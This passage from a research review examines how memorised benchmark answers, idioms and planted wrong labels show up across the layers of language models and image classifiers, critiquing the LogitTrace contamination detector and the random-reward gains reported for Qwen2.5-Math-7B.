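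He and colleagues support their interpretation with Grad-CAM, a technique that estimates how strongly each part of a classifier's input affects its score. For contaminated problems, the influence peaked sharply in shallow layers, while for clean ones it was smoother and appeared in deeper layers. This shows which layers the small classifier relies on after being trained on all of them. It doesn't show that the language model itself does anything important in those layers.

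Other work on factual questions also points to the later half of the network. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models a prompt that contradicted a fact they had learned, then used the logit lens to compare the memorised answer with the one in the prompt. In every model family, the two separated decisively only in the second half of the network. This experiment compared two answers to the same question, whereas LogitTrace compares different questions. Still, if recalled answers generally became readable in the first few layers, one would expect to see some sign of that here too.

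### Planting a memory with LoRA

All the results so far compare one group of problems with another. In the next experiment, He and colleagues changed what the model had seen. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on a small set of clean problems with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction, made from two thin matrices, to each chosen weight matrix. The width of the thin matrices is called the rank, and a higher rank lets the correction store more information. They applied corrections to both the MLP and attention weights, and trained the model for 32 passes through the text.

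He and colleagues then ran their existing classifier on the same problems. It flagged 2.2% of them as contaminated before training, and 44.3% at rank 256 and 45.1% at rank 512 afterwards, while exact reconstruction of the problems reached 78.5%. For one problem they followed in detail, the predicted probability of contamination was 0.20 in the original model, 0.62 at rank 16, 0.92 at rank 64 and 0.98 at rank 256.

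This is the best evidence in the paper. The questions are the same before and after training, so neither their difficulty nor their style can explain the change in the classifier's output. This is also evidence that LogitTrace does more than distinguish one benchmark from another. The classifier and its threshold stay the same too, and He and colleagues had trained the classifier on other examples, so it was not fitted to this experiment. It receives only the digit readings, not the words of the problem, yet its output still changes after the training. The change is larger when the model has more capacity to memorise, as one would expect if the classifier were tracking memory.

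If the model could reproduce 78.5% of the problems and the classifier flagged at most 45.1%, then at least 33 in every 100 problems were reproducible but unflagged, which is over two fifths of those the model could reproduce. The researchers planted these memories themselves, so their presence is as certain as it can be, yet the classifier still missed many of them. It did far better on naturally contaminated problems in the same model, with an F1 of 88.9%. Perhaps years of exposure to many copies of a problem leave a clearer trace than 32 passes with LoRA, or perhaps the natural comparison contains something besides memory that makes the problems easier to classify.

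The experiment also lacks a control. He and colleagues give detailed training settings in their appendix, but they describe no model trained in the same way on unrelated problems. Without one, the rise from 2.2% to 45.1% could partly be the kind of general shift that Curth and colleagues saw after full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also leave a more specific trace on unrelated inputs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics, including versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary, unrelated text and averaged the difference between their middle-layer vectors over the first few tokens. This average gave a good indication of the training topic. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, it decoded into tokens such as "stocks"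 and "investments". Narrow training had added a roughly constant bias towards its subject, whatever text the model was reading. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this bias.

If fine-tuning made the model favour certain digits regardless of the problem, the results would look much like those of the LoRA test. In He and colleagues' heat maps for a single problem, one digit starts to dominate the early layers after fine-tuning, more clearly at higher ranks, "even when the chosen digit does not correspond to the correct answer". A model that had stored the answer ought to favour the correct digit, whereas one that had learned a general preference for, say, "1" at the start of an answer would favour "1" on trained and untrained problems alike. Because of the fine-tuning study, researchers cannot assume that Llama learned no such preference here. But the study doesn't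 show that it did, because it looked at the first few tokens of web text, not at the answer position of a mathematics problem.

He and colleagues argue that the steady rise with rank "cannot be explained by noise or spurious correlations". The rise does rule out noise, but rank changes the capacity of the correction, not the number of times the model sees a problem. More capacity could increase memorisation, but it could also shift the model's general behaviour more, so both explanations predict the rise.

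One could easily run the missing control by training a second LoRA on different mathematics problems, with the same settings and number of passes, and then running the classifier on the original set. The causal claim would be well supported if the flagged share stayed near 2.2%, but would lose almost all its support if the share rose to 40%. Whether the training text included answers also needs checking, since the appendix mentions only problems joined together and cut into blocks of 1,024 tokens. If He and colleagues left the answers out, the model had no new answer to recall, and its more decisive digit readings must have another source.

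### An early digit that need not be the answer

The wrong early digits matter beyond the LoRA test because the hypothesis, as usually stated, is that the memorised answer takes the lead early and keeps it. In the first version of their paper, He and colleagues call the idea that contaminated problems simply lock on early "an oversimplification". They describe contaminated problems as having earlier and more concentrated readings than clean ones. This description concerns the shape of the trajectory and doesn't specify which digit leads.

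Suppose the correct answer starts with 7, but the digit readings begin to favour 3 at layer 8. If the model outputs 7, the early lead did not last, and the model settled late by the definition of the commitment layer. If it outputs 3, it settled early on a wrong answer, and it is not obvious what it has recalled. The 3 might be copied from the question, belong to a step in the solution, or be a default that the model outputs when it has no answer, made to look decisive by the rescaling. The trajectory looks like recall in the ordinary sense only when the early digit is the first digit of the stored answer.

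The classifier learns from all of these cases together. It gets no information about which digit is correct, and He and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets them apply the detector to a benchmark without knowing the answers. However, it also means that an early wrong digit can count as evidence of memorisation as much as an early right one. To support the usual hypothesis, one would have to score the contaminated problems separately by whether the early leading digit matches the answer, and count how many are in the group where it does.

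### What the labels measure

The quality of the training labels limits how accurate the classifier can be. When the training data is not available to search for the problems, the completion test is a reasonable substitute. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a problem and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly. The table shows some of their results for two of the models in the LogitTrace experiments.

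| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 80% / 60% of the text | Llama 3.1-8B, from 80% / 60% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8% / 54.6% | 17.8% / 3.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7% / 0% | 10.0% / 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 2.9% / 0.4% | 2.2% / 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 5.0% / 0% | 5.0% / 0% |

There is very strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model reproduced the rest word for word in hundreds of cases, far too many to be luck. From the same partial text, it gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, a set released in May 2025. It had evidently stored answers along with the questions. The "contaminated" label is therefore probably right for most of the Qwen examples, if they come from benchmarks like MATH-500.

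The evidence of contamination is much weaker for Llama. Given 60% of the text, Llama 3.1-8B completed only 19 of the 500 problems. Given 80%, it completed 89, but a completion from so much text proves less, as the AIME 2025 row shows. AIME is an American school competition, and its 2025 edition took place after both models came out. Yet given 80% of the text, Qwen reproduced the endings of five problems and Llama those of three. The models must have guessed, in the sense of *Guess or Recall?*, which is not so difficult when a competition problem ends with a stock request. Selecting contaminated problems by completion therefore means choosing between a strict test, which leaves very few examples for Llama, and a lenient one, which lets guesses in.

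Guesses bias the comparison. Problems with predictable wording are the most likely to pass a completion test, and they are often standard exercises with predictable answers. A model could settle early on such an answer without having seen the problem. The clean problems are not selected this way and include the oddly worded and unusual ones. The trajectories of the two groups would then differ somewhat even if neither group had been in the training data.

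The problems labelled "clean" may not be clean either. Minerva Math has been public since 2022, two years before Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 appeared, so it could easily be in their training data. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat it as contaminated for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the model's score on it rose sharply after training with false rewards. The completion test suggests otherwise. Given 60% of the text of each problem, the same model rebuilt only one of the 272, about as poor a result as on LiveMathBench. Both findings can be correct, because a model may know an answer without being able to recite the question. LogitTrace is meant to detect this kind of memory, so a model's failure to recite a problem is only weak evidence that the problem is clean.

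The low false-alarm rate, 5.6%, is limited evidence of what the classifier has learned. If Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the answers to many of the Minerva Math problems, a classifier that detected memorisation would flag them, and He and colleagues would count them as false alarms. Unless Minerva Math makes up only a small part of the clean set, the false-alarm rate would then be high. So either the model has memorised few of these answers and the "clean" label is largely correct, or it has memorised many and the classifier passes them as clean because they look like Minerva problems. We can't tell which from the published error rate.

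The second possibility is plausible because the contaminated and clean examples come from different benchmarks. Minerva Math consists largely of university science problems, whereas MATH-500 has the style of school competitions. Answers in the two sets differ in form, and the classifier can detect this through the ten digit channels. If answers in one benchmark start with "1" more often than in the other, the channel for "1" will tend to rise on that benchmark's problems, and the classifier can use this regardless of when the rise occurs. A classifier that had learned to recognise benchmarks would do just as well on the held-out problems, since they come from the same benchmarks as the training problems.

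He and colleagues could have made this shortcut harder to use without collecting new data. If they had sorted the ten values at each layer from largest to smallest, the classifier's input would have shown how strongly the reading favoured one digit, but not which one. Entropy and the maximum already leave out the digit's identity. A classifier trained on only those two channels and their changes would be closer to a test of commitment itself, and would show how much of the 95.2% remains.

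### The MMLU result

He and colleagues also applied the classifier trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the mathematics questions in MMLU, whose true contamination status is unknown. It labelled 94.9% of them "seen-like" and 5.1% "not-seen". The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on the seen-like group. Its mean reciprocal rank, which gives full credit when the correct answer is the top candidate, half when it is second and so on, was also higher, by 0.23.

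Taken at face value, the first figure is startling. Let $c$ be the contaminated share of MMLU mathematics, and suppose that the error rates measured on Qwen2.5-7B apply here too. The flagged share should then be

$$0.956\,c + 0.056\,(1 - c) = 0.949$$

which gives $c \approx 0.99$. Practically the entire mathematics section would be in the training data. That is not absurd for a famous benchmark that has been online since 2020. But the classifier had learned from mathematics problems in a few particular benchmarks, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, many of them fairly easy. On unfamiliar material the false-alarm rate could be anything. If it were 90%, a benchmark with no contamination at all would produce nearly the same headline number.

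The gap in accuracy fits the memory explanation, since a model should do better on questions it has seen. It fits equally well if the classifier was picking out easy questions, which would produce a large gap even on a completely clean test. A more informative check would have compared the scores on the two groups of another model that had certainly not trained on MMLU. If that model showed the same gap, the classifier would have found easy questions, not contaminated ones.

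He and colleagues rightly caution that the labels "seen-like" and "not-seen" only describe the detector's output and are not definitive evidence about contamination. Yet a few lines later they conclude that the detector "recovers hidden memorization signals" and that a substantial part of the model's success on these questions may come from recall. That conclusion doesn't follow if the labels only describe the detector's output.

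### How the causal claim changed

In the first version, He and colleagues write that the LoRA experiments offer "strong causal evidence" that the trajectories are a genuine footprint of memorisation, and that the rising score of their single example must come from the injected exposure. Their claims are more cautious in the abstract of the later version, where the method is called LogitTrace. There they write that it analyses "memorization-like decision dynamics", that contaminated examples "tend to" show earlier commitment, and that repeated exposure to the target problems induces "similar trajectory patterns". They now describe the result as a useful lens for studying memorisation-like behaviour, no longer as a footprint of memorisation itself.

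The new wording, "Exposure induces similar patterns", is better because it claims only that exposure causes the patterns. A contamination detector also needs the diagnostic claim, that the patterns are evidence of exposure. Even the causal claim goes slightly beyond the experiment until someone runs the control. The LoRA test showed that fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on a set of problems makes its digit trajectories on those problems look more like the trajectories that He and colleagues had labelled contaminated, but it is still unknown whether fine-tuning on other problems would have the same effect.

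## Memorised phrases that appear early and memorised errors that appear late

He and colleagues had to guess which problems Qwen and Llama had seen in training. Other researchers have avoided much of this guesswork by choosing text that a model could hardly complete without having memorised it, or by planting wrong answers in the training data. Their results seem to conflict. Memorised phrases become the top-ranked prediction around the middle of the network, well before the model becomes confident in them, whereas memorised errors often displace the right answer only in the last layers.

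### Idioms as stored text

*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) sets two requirements for text that tests recall. The last word must be the only correct continuation in any context, and it must depend on the whole prompt. "Crying over spilt" meets both. Someone reasoning from the meaning alone might add "water" or "juice", and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" suggests "milk". "It's raining cats and" fails the second requirement because "cats" already suggests "dogs".

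The researchers took existing collections of English idioms and removed those with fewer than four words, those whose last word could be predicted from a fragment by most of four small language models, and those whose last word was close in meaning to another word in the idiom. This left 814 idioms, less than half of the original set. For each model, they treated an idiom as memorised if the model completed it correctly (392 idioms for GPT-2 large). They compared these with the idioms the model got wrong and with Wikipedia snippets of similar length.

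Haviv and colleagues read each layer with the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does, though their formula leaves out the final normalisation. They tracked the token that the model eventually predicted, right or wrong. On memorised idioms in GPT-2 large, that token's average rank improved from about 3,000 to near the top by layer 20 of 36, while its probability stayed below 0.1. The probability then rose steeply and ended above 0.6. They call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. On the other two groups, the phases were much less distinct, and the final probability was only about 0.2.

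Layer 20 of 36 is past the midpoint, so "early" here means before the model is confident, not close to the input. The memorised idioms also started further from the top than other predictions in the same model, at an average rank of 3,000 compared with about 1,500. Haviv and colleagues suggest that ordinary predictions often follow from local patterns, such as common word pairs, which the first layers can detect, whereas an idiom depends on the whole prompt. Starting ranks varied widely, however, and in GPT-2 medium, 55% of the memorised idioms formed a cluster whose final token ranked well from the start.

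A bigger problem is that "memorised" here means "completed correctly". The idiom groups therefore differ in accuracy and confidence as well as in memory. Haviv and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell them apart, and the accuracies show which readings were useful (chance is 50%):

| Input to the classifier | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
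| Probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Probability at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |

BERT is an older kind of transformer that fills in a missing word. Rank, the measure closest to early commitment, did worst in all four models. In GPT-2 large, using the probabilities at all 36 layers was only 0.7 points better than using the output probability, which anyone can obtain without looking inside the model.

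The researchers also ran a causal test on 100 memorised idioms in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They zeroed most of the MLP activity in up to three consecutive layers at a time. The share of idioms whose prediction changed fell steeply as the zeroed layers moved up through the first ten. Zeroing upper layers rarely changed the prediction and usually only lowered its probability. This fits the idea that early layers retrieve the idiom, but the researchers tested only memorised idioms. Early layers may matter just as much for other text, and the first layer probably does, since Belrose and colleagues found that removing it from Pythia ruined ordinary predictions too. Zeroing late layers will also rarely change a prediction that already has a large lead, whether or not it was memorised.

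The two phases appeared again with facts. GPT-2 medium correctly completed 786 of 17,855 statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is", and the right token reached the top ranks at around layer 16 of 24. This is later still and agrees with the finding in *Memory vs. Context?* that memorised facts separate from rival answers only in the second half of the network.

### Longer passages

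An idiom is a single missing word. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied longer passages in 20 models from six families, all with public training data. They gave each model 32 tokens from its own training data and let it generate the next 32, always taking the most probable token. The memorisation score is the share of positions at which the generated token $x_k$ matches the real one, $y_k$:

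$$M = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}[x_k = y_k]$$

A passage counts as memorised if $M = 1$ and as unmemorised if $M = 0$, which means that not one token matched.

The logit lens showed the same overall pattern in both groups, with probability rising gradually in the early layers and then jumping in the later ones. After the jump, the probability of memorised tokens was often more than 0.5 higher. Chen, Han and Miyao conclude that the jump is mainly a general part of producing output, not a sign of memory. A late rise in probability is therefore not evidence against memorisation either.

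This is compatible with the idiom results, in which the token's rank improved before its probability jumped. Chen, Han and Miyao plot only probability, so their models could have a candidate promotion phase that the curves don't show.

The gap of 0.5 is partly a result of how the passages were selected. A passage scores 1 only if the model ranks the real token first at all 32 positions, and 0 if none of the model's tokens match the real ones. If the curve for unmemorised passages follows the real tokens, it has to end low. If it follows the tokens that the model generated instead, the gap reflects a difference in confidence, as with the idioms. The two groups probably also contain different kinds of text. In the larger Pythia models, about three quarters of the memorised passages came from sources that the researchers class as structural, such as code, where the next token is often easy to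 predict.

Chen, Han and Miyao propose that early layers retrieve a memorised passage and later layers turn it into output probabilities. Their evidence is indirect. When they added random noise after the first layer, later layers partly corrected its effect, but less so on memorised text. They also disabled attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, and found that the heads important across many kinds of memorised text were mostly in the early and middle layers of Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B. They tested the heads only on memorised passages, so the same heads may be just as important for other text.

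*Guess or Recall?* trained small classifiers on the attention patterns of Pythia models to find which patterns mattered for guessed and recalled passages. Guessed passages, where at least about half of the continuation follows from the prompt, depended on attention in the lower layers. Recalled passages depended on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. If this carries over to readings of the residual stream, an answer that appears in early layers is more a sign of predictable text than of stored text.

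Training can also store a passage in a different layer from the one where it becomes readable. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, calculated how training updates to each layer of Pythia models raise or lower the error on memorised passages, and found that the lower layers were most involved. But changing a weight in layer 3 can alter a vector without affecting the ranking of tokens until layer 25, after other layers have processed the vector.

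### Wrong labels in image classifiers

Research on fitted errors began with image classifiers. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, introduced prediction depth, the layer from which a simple classifier on the hidden states agrees with the network's final output. Other researchers have since used it to look for misleading cues. To classify an image at a given layer, the simple classifier finds the 30 training images with the most similar vectors at that layer and takes their most common label. If $c_k(x)$ is that label at layer $k$ and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's final output for image $x$, the prediction depth is

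$$d(x) = \min\{\ell : c_k(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}$$

Prediction depth is defined like the commitment layer, but with a vote among similar images in place of the top token. As a result, it can miss an early trace of a memorised error. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog" in the training data, and an early layer detects a detail unique to that photograph, which later layers use to output "dog". The photograph's vector may still lie among those of other cats at the early layer, so the vote there will be "cat". The vote changes to "dog" only once the network has moved the vector in among those of dogs.

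Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three kinds of network on four standard image sets. Predictions tended to settle in earlier layers for typical images than for mislabelled or confusing ones. In one experiment, they gave random labels to 40% of the training images in the ten-class CIFAR10 set and trained a VGG16 network until it fitted them. For the relabelled images, the vote increasingly favoured the true class in the early layers, then switched to the random label in later layers. During training, the network had likewise classified these images correctly before learning their wrong labels.

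*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) found much the same with another measure. The researchers randomised some labels in CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and estimated how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes at each layer of VGG-16. Even after the network had fitted the random labels, its early layers grouped the relabelled images by their true class. Grouping by the random label appeared abruptly in the later layers. When the researchers reset only the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training, the network recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy it had reached before memorising.

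They also explain why a network learns the true labels first. Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the error. For the weight from feature $\beta$ to class $\alpha$ in the last layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{dep}}}{\partial w_{\alpha\beta}} = -\left\langle P(\alpha \mid x)\left(\phi_\beta(x) - \bar{\phi}_\beta\right)\right\rangle$$

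Here $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the strength of the feature in image $x$, $\bar{\phi}_\beta$ is its average strength, and $P(\alpha \mid x)$ is 1 if the image has label $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. The angle brackets mean an average over the training images. If most images labelled "cat" show pointed ears, their terms have the same sign and add up. Images labelled "cat" at random share no such feature, so their terms roughly cancel. By the time training starts to fit the random labels, the network already favours the true ones.

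Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, report that the layers that contribute to memorisation in image classifiers are generally not the final ones, and that around five neurons or channels are often enough to hold a memorised example. This is compatible with memorised errors appearing late, since a few early neurons could start a change that becomes visible only in later layers. The finding is harder to reconcile with the resetting experiment, which also changed weights and pointed to a single late layer.

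### Wrong answers in small transformers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on transformers, using questions that can be solved by a definite method. One task was four-digit addition. They gave 2%, 5% or 10% of the 40,000 training sums a random answer that was wrong in every digit. The other task required two facts, as in "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text states that Drew mentors Adam and has a crush on Helen, so the correct answer is Helen. For a small share of the training questions, they replaced the correct answer with a random name.

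The researchers trained small models from scratch, with four layers for addition and eight for the two-fact questions. By the end of training, the models answered nearly all unseen questions correctly and also reproduced nearly all the planted errors. As with images, the correct answers came first. After 4,000 steps, the addition model gave the correct answer to almost every sum with a planted error, although it had never seen those correct answers. The planted answers began to replace the correct ones after about step 5,000.

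Du and colleagues used the logit lens to read the first digit of the answer in the finished model, which outputs the planted answers. On altered sums, the second-to-last layer favoured the correct digit about 50% of the time and the planted digit about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. So the model still did at least some of the addition for these sums and then overrode the result, rather than replacing addition with a lookup.

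The reading at the second-to-last layer may reflect only part of the addition. Adding the two thousands digits and ignoring any carry from the other columns also gets the first digit right about half the time. The reading is still clearly a trace of addition, because always guessing the most common first digit would be right only about 22% of the time.

On the two-fact questions, a trained probe at layer 5 recovered the correct name for more than 30% of the altered questions, compared with 5% by guessing. The order of events was less clear-cut here, because the planted names had begun to be readable at layer 4.

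Du and colleagues then tested whether the planted answers depend on the reasoning. For the question about Adam, they removed the linearly readable trace of the intermediate person, Drew, from the residual stream. This substantially lowered the probability of planted answers, which would not happen if the model simply looked them up. It lowered the probability of correct answers to unseen questions even more. In the addition model, they replaced MLP activations with those from a checkpoint saved before memorisation. This sharply weakened the planted answers and left ordinary addition almost intact, so the model had memorised them through a small adjustment to the mechanism it uses for addition. For the sum 3536 + 4028, with the planted answer 6108 instead of 7564, one influential neuron had an activation of 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 after it.

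In a four-layer model, the difference between an early and a late answer is small, so Du and colleagues also trained the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture from random weights on the same sums. Correct answers again appeared in earlier layers and planted wrong ones in later layers. This model had also learned only addition, so how a general language model would process an occasional wrong answer remains uncertain.

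### Agreement and conflict with a general rule

These results fit together if the layer at which a memorised answer appears depends on what the transformer would favour without the memory. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a toy model can treat the general rule and the memory as separate contributions to an answer's score. In an eight-layer example, the rule adds 1 point per layer to the answer it favours, and a memory adds 2 points per layer to the stored answer from layer 4 onwards. All other answers stay at 5 points.

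| Case | Scores that decide it | Layer at which the final answer takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Rule's answer has 6 points against 5 | 6 |
| Memory agrees with the rule | Shared answer has 4 + 2 = 6 points against 5 | 4 |
| Memory contradicts the rule | Stored answer has 8 points against 7 for the rule's answer | 7 |

The memory starts to act at layer 4 in both cases, but it makes the answer settle earlier in one and later in the other. Real networks are more complicated. For example, Du and colleagues found that planted answers depend on the reasoning, so the two contributions are not independent. But the direction of the effect depends only on the contributions being added together.

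Baldock and colleagues provide a good test of this idea. They trained 250 networks on CIFAR10, each time leaving out a random tenth of the images, and compared each image's prediction depth in networks that had trained on it and networks that hadn't. Some images, including mislabelled ones, look like members of another class. Networks that hadn't trained on these images settled in early layers on the class they resembled, while networks that had trained on them settled in later layers on the label in the training data.

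Other images resembled both their own class and another. When the network had not trained on them, its early layers usually favoured the right label and its later layers switched to a wrong one. For the 100 most extreme cases, the vote at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the full network only 25%. When the network had trained on such images, it settled early on the right label. So training on an image delayed the answer when the label contradicted the early layers and brought it forward when the label agreed with them. Baldock and colleagues picked these groups by their prediction depths, so the groups were bound to differ in depth. The useful evidence is that the images in each group are the kind the explanation predicts.

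If the explanation is right, a stronger rule should also take more layers to override. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer transformers on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the training labels wrong. For each task, they found the first layer at which the mislabelled texts were, on average, closer to the class of their wrong label than to their original class. This crossing came later on tasks where the models generalised better, with a rank correlation of 0.75 over all models and between 0.72 and 0.94 within each one. It came early on tasks where the models had learned little, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Twelve tasks is a small sample, and most of those with late crossings had more than two classes, though they also repeated some of the analysis with two-class versions.

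The order of learning during training is also consistent with this pattern. A network can memorise planted errors only after it has learned the rule they contradict, but it seems to memorise text without this delay. Eichin and colleagues found that within the first 1,000 training steps, less than 1% of training, Pythia-1B's error was already lower on passages it would eventually memorise than on comparable passages. By step 10,000, when the model's grasp of basic grammar first levelled off, it already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages.

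### What the explanation leaves open

Haviv and colleagues selected idioms because general knowledge of English does not lead to the last word. Idioms therefore differ from correct sums, which follow from the rules of addition. The last word of an idiom, however, has no single strong rival. "Water", "juice" and "wine" are all possible after "crying over spilt", and none has as much support as 7 has as the correct first digit of 3536 + 4028. The lack of a strong rival may be enough for the stored word to take the lead by the middle of the network, but it is no reason to expect that word earlier than an ordinary easy word.

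Eichin and colleagues estimated how updates from other training data affect memorised passages. Those updates tended to undo the memorisation of passages that occur more than five times in the training data, which suggests that the model needs the repetitions to keep them. The effect was close to zero for rarer memorised passages. By analogy with planted errors, the frequently repeated passages might settle in later layers, but Eichin and colleagues did not measure the layer at which either kind becomes readable.

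Differences in architecture could also affect the layer at which memorised errors appear. An early layer of a convolutional network processes only small patches of an image and may be unable to recognise a particular photograph, whereas a transformer's first attention layer can draw on the whole prompt. Dankers and Titov chose their set-up partly to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of images. In their transformers, mislabelled texts moved gradually towards the wrong class from the first layers onwards. Replacing the bottom six layers with layers from a model trained on correct labels removed the wrong answers on every task, while replacing the top six had a similar effect on only a few. The late, abrupt switch in image classifiers is therefore not a general property of memorised errors, although strong rules do seem to delay them.

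Some of the remaining difference may come from the studies' different measurements. The idiom study tracked one token's rank, the image studies measured how groups of examples cluster, and Du and colleagues used both a lens and trained probes. None of these studies compared correct and incorrect memories in the same pretrained language model with the same lens. One could adapt Singh's design to do this by fine-tuning one model on a set of questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones, and a second model on the same questions with the halves swapped.

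The explanation predicts that a memorised benchmark answer, such as those Qwen2.5-Math recalls, will settle early mainly when the model's other computation supports it or produces no strong alternative. If the benchmark's answer key contains a mistake that the model has memorised, the wrong answer may well settle late. A detector that looks for early answers would then probably classify the question as uncontaminated, although reproducing a mistake from the answer key is unusually good evidence that the model was trained on the key.

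## Recalled answers in Qwen2.5-Math after training on false rewards

Recalled benchmark answers may settle at different depths, which is a reason to trace some of them through a model that has almost certainly memorised them. Yan and colleagues attempted this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They used the odd finding that the model's test scores rose even when its training rewarded random or wrong answers.

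### Rewards without information

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can verify. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. Training then makes the better solutions more probable and the worse ones less so. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the size of the push depends on how a solution's reward $r_i$ compares with the rewards of the whole group:

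$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one of four solutions is right, it gets a value of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

If a coin toss replaces the program, a right solution is equally likely to become more or less probable, so on average the model learns nothing about mathematics from the rewards. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites figures from the original experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that Qwen also improved when the reward went to solutions that matched a popular wrong answer.

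### The contamination explanation

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had already memorised many of the answers and that the training helped it produce them. Their main evidence is their completion test, because mathematical skill can't supply the missing part of a question. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 39.2% of cases and gave the correct answer in 41.2%. Given the fragment "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about how many $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power, and gave the right answer, 7.

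If the answers were already in memory, formatting partly explains why the model did not give them before. The untrained model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat template, which wraps the question in markers for a conversation, and 72.2% without it. The 21.6-point difference is almost the same as the gain from random rewards in the original experiment. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent improvement comes from the model adapting to the template.

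Researchers agree less about how random rewards could teach a model anything, even a format. One proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how far an update may change a token's probability, here to 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping doesn't stop its rise. Random updates would then strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, including memorised answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that this bias is too weak to act as a learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain.

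Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, so that the model could not have memorised the answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. Correct rewards improved its scores steadily. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems that mostly disappeared with 10 steps, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematical ability does not explain the MATH-500 gains, but this is too strong, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in more than their novelty. Random rewards might bring out a skill that helps with competition problems but not with long calculations.

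Random rewards can raise scores even on problems that no model has seen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained intermediate versions of OLMo 2 on newly generated school arithmetic. One late version started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs with random rewards. Essentially all of that gain came from four runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. At other late versions, the average change was as low as −11.8 points.

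Mao and colleagues then replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a set format. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. These runs had no questions to memorise, so training must have brought out something the model could already do, perhaps only the ability to follow the requested format reliably.

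Contamination and elicited skill may both contribute to Qwen's gains on MATH-500, possibly on different questions in the same test run. This makes it harder to study recall by looking at answers that changed from wrong to right.

### Questions that changed from wrong to right

Yan and colleagues compare the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on false rewards. They call questions that only the trained model got right "leakage" items, and questions that both models got right "stable" items. They treat the leakage items as memorised and the stable items as solved by reasoning.

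The rule does not test whether the model recalled an answer. Yan and colleagues also apply it to LiveMathBench, which they regard as free of contamination, and attribute the improvement there to better formatting and latent ability. So they accept that an answer can change from wrong to right without recall. The stable group may also contain recalled answers, because a model that has memorised a MATH-500 answer well may give it both before and after training. If many stable items are memorised, comparing the two groups partly means comparing memories that are easy to retrieve with ones that are hard to retrieve.

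The "wrong before" label is also unreliable. When Yan and colleagues tested the original model on a set of MATH-500 leakage items, it got 78% of them right, although these are defined as items it had got wrong. The score presumably changed because the sampling or the settings differed, but the original model could already answer many of these questions.

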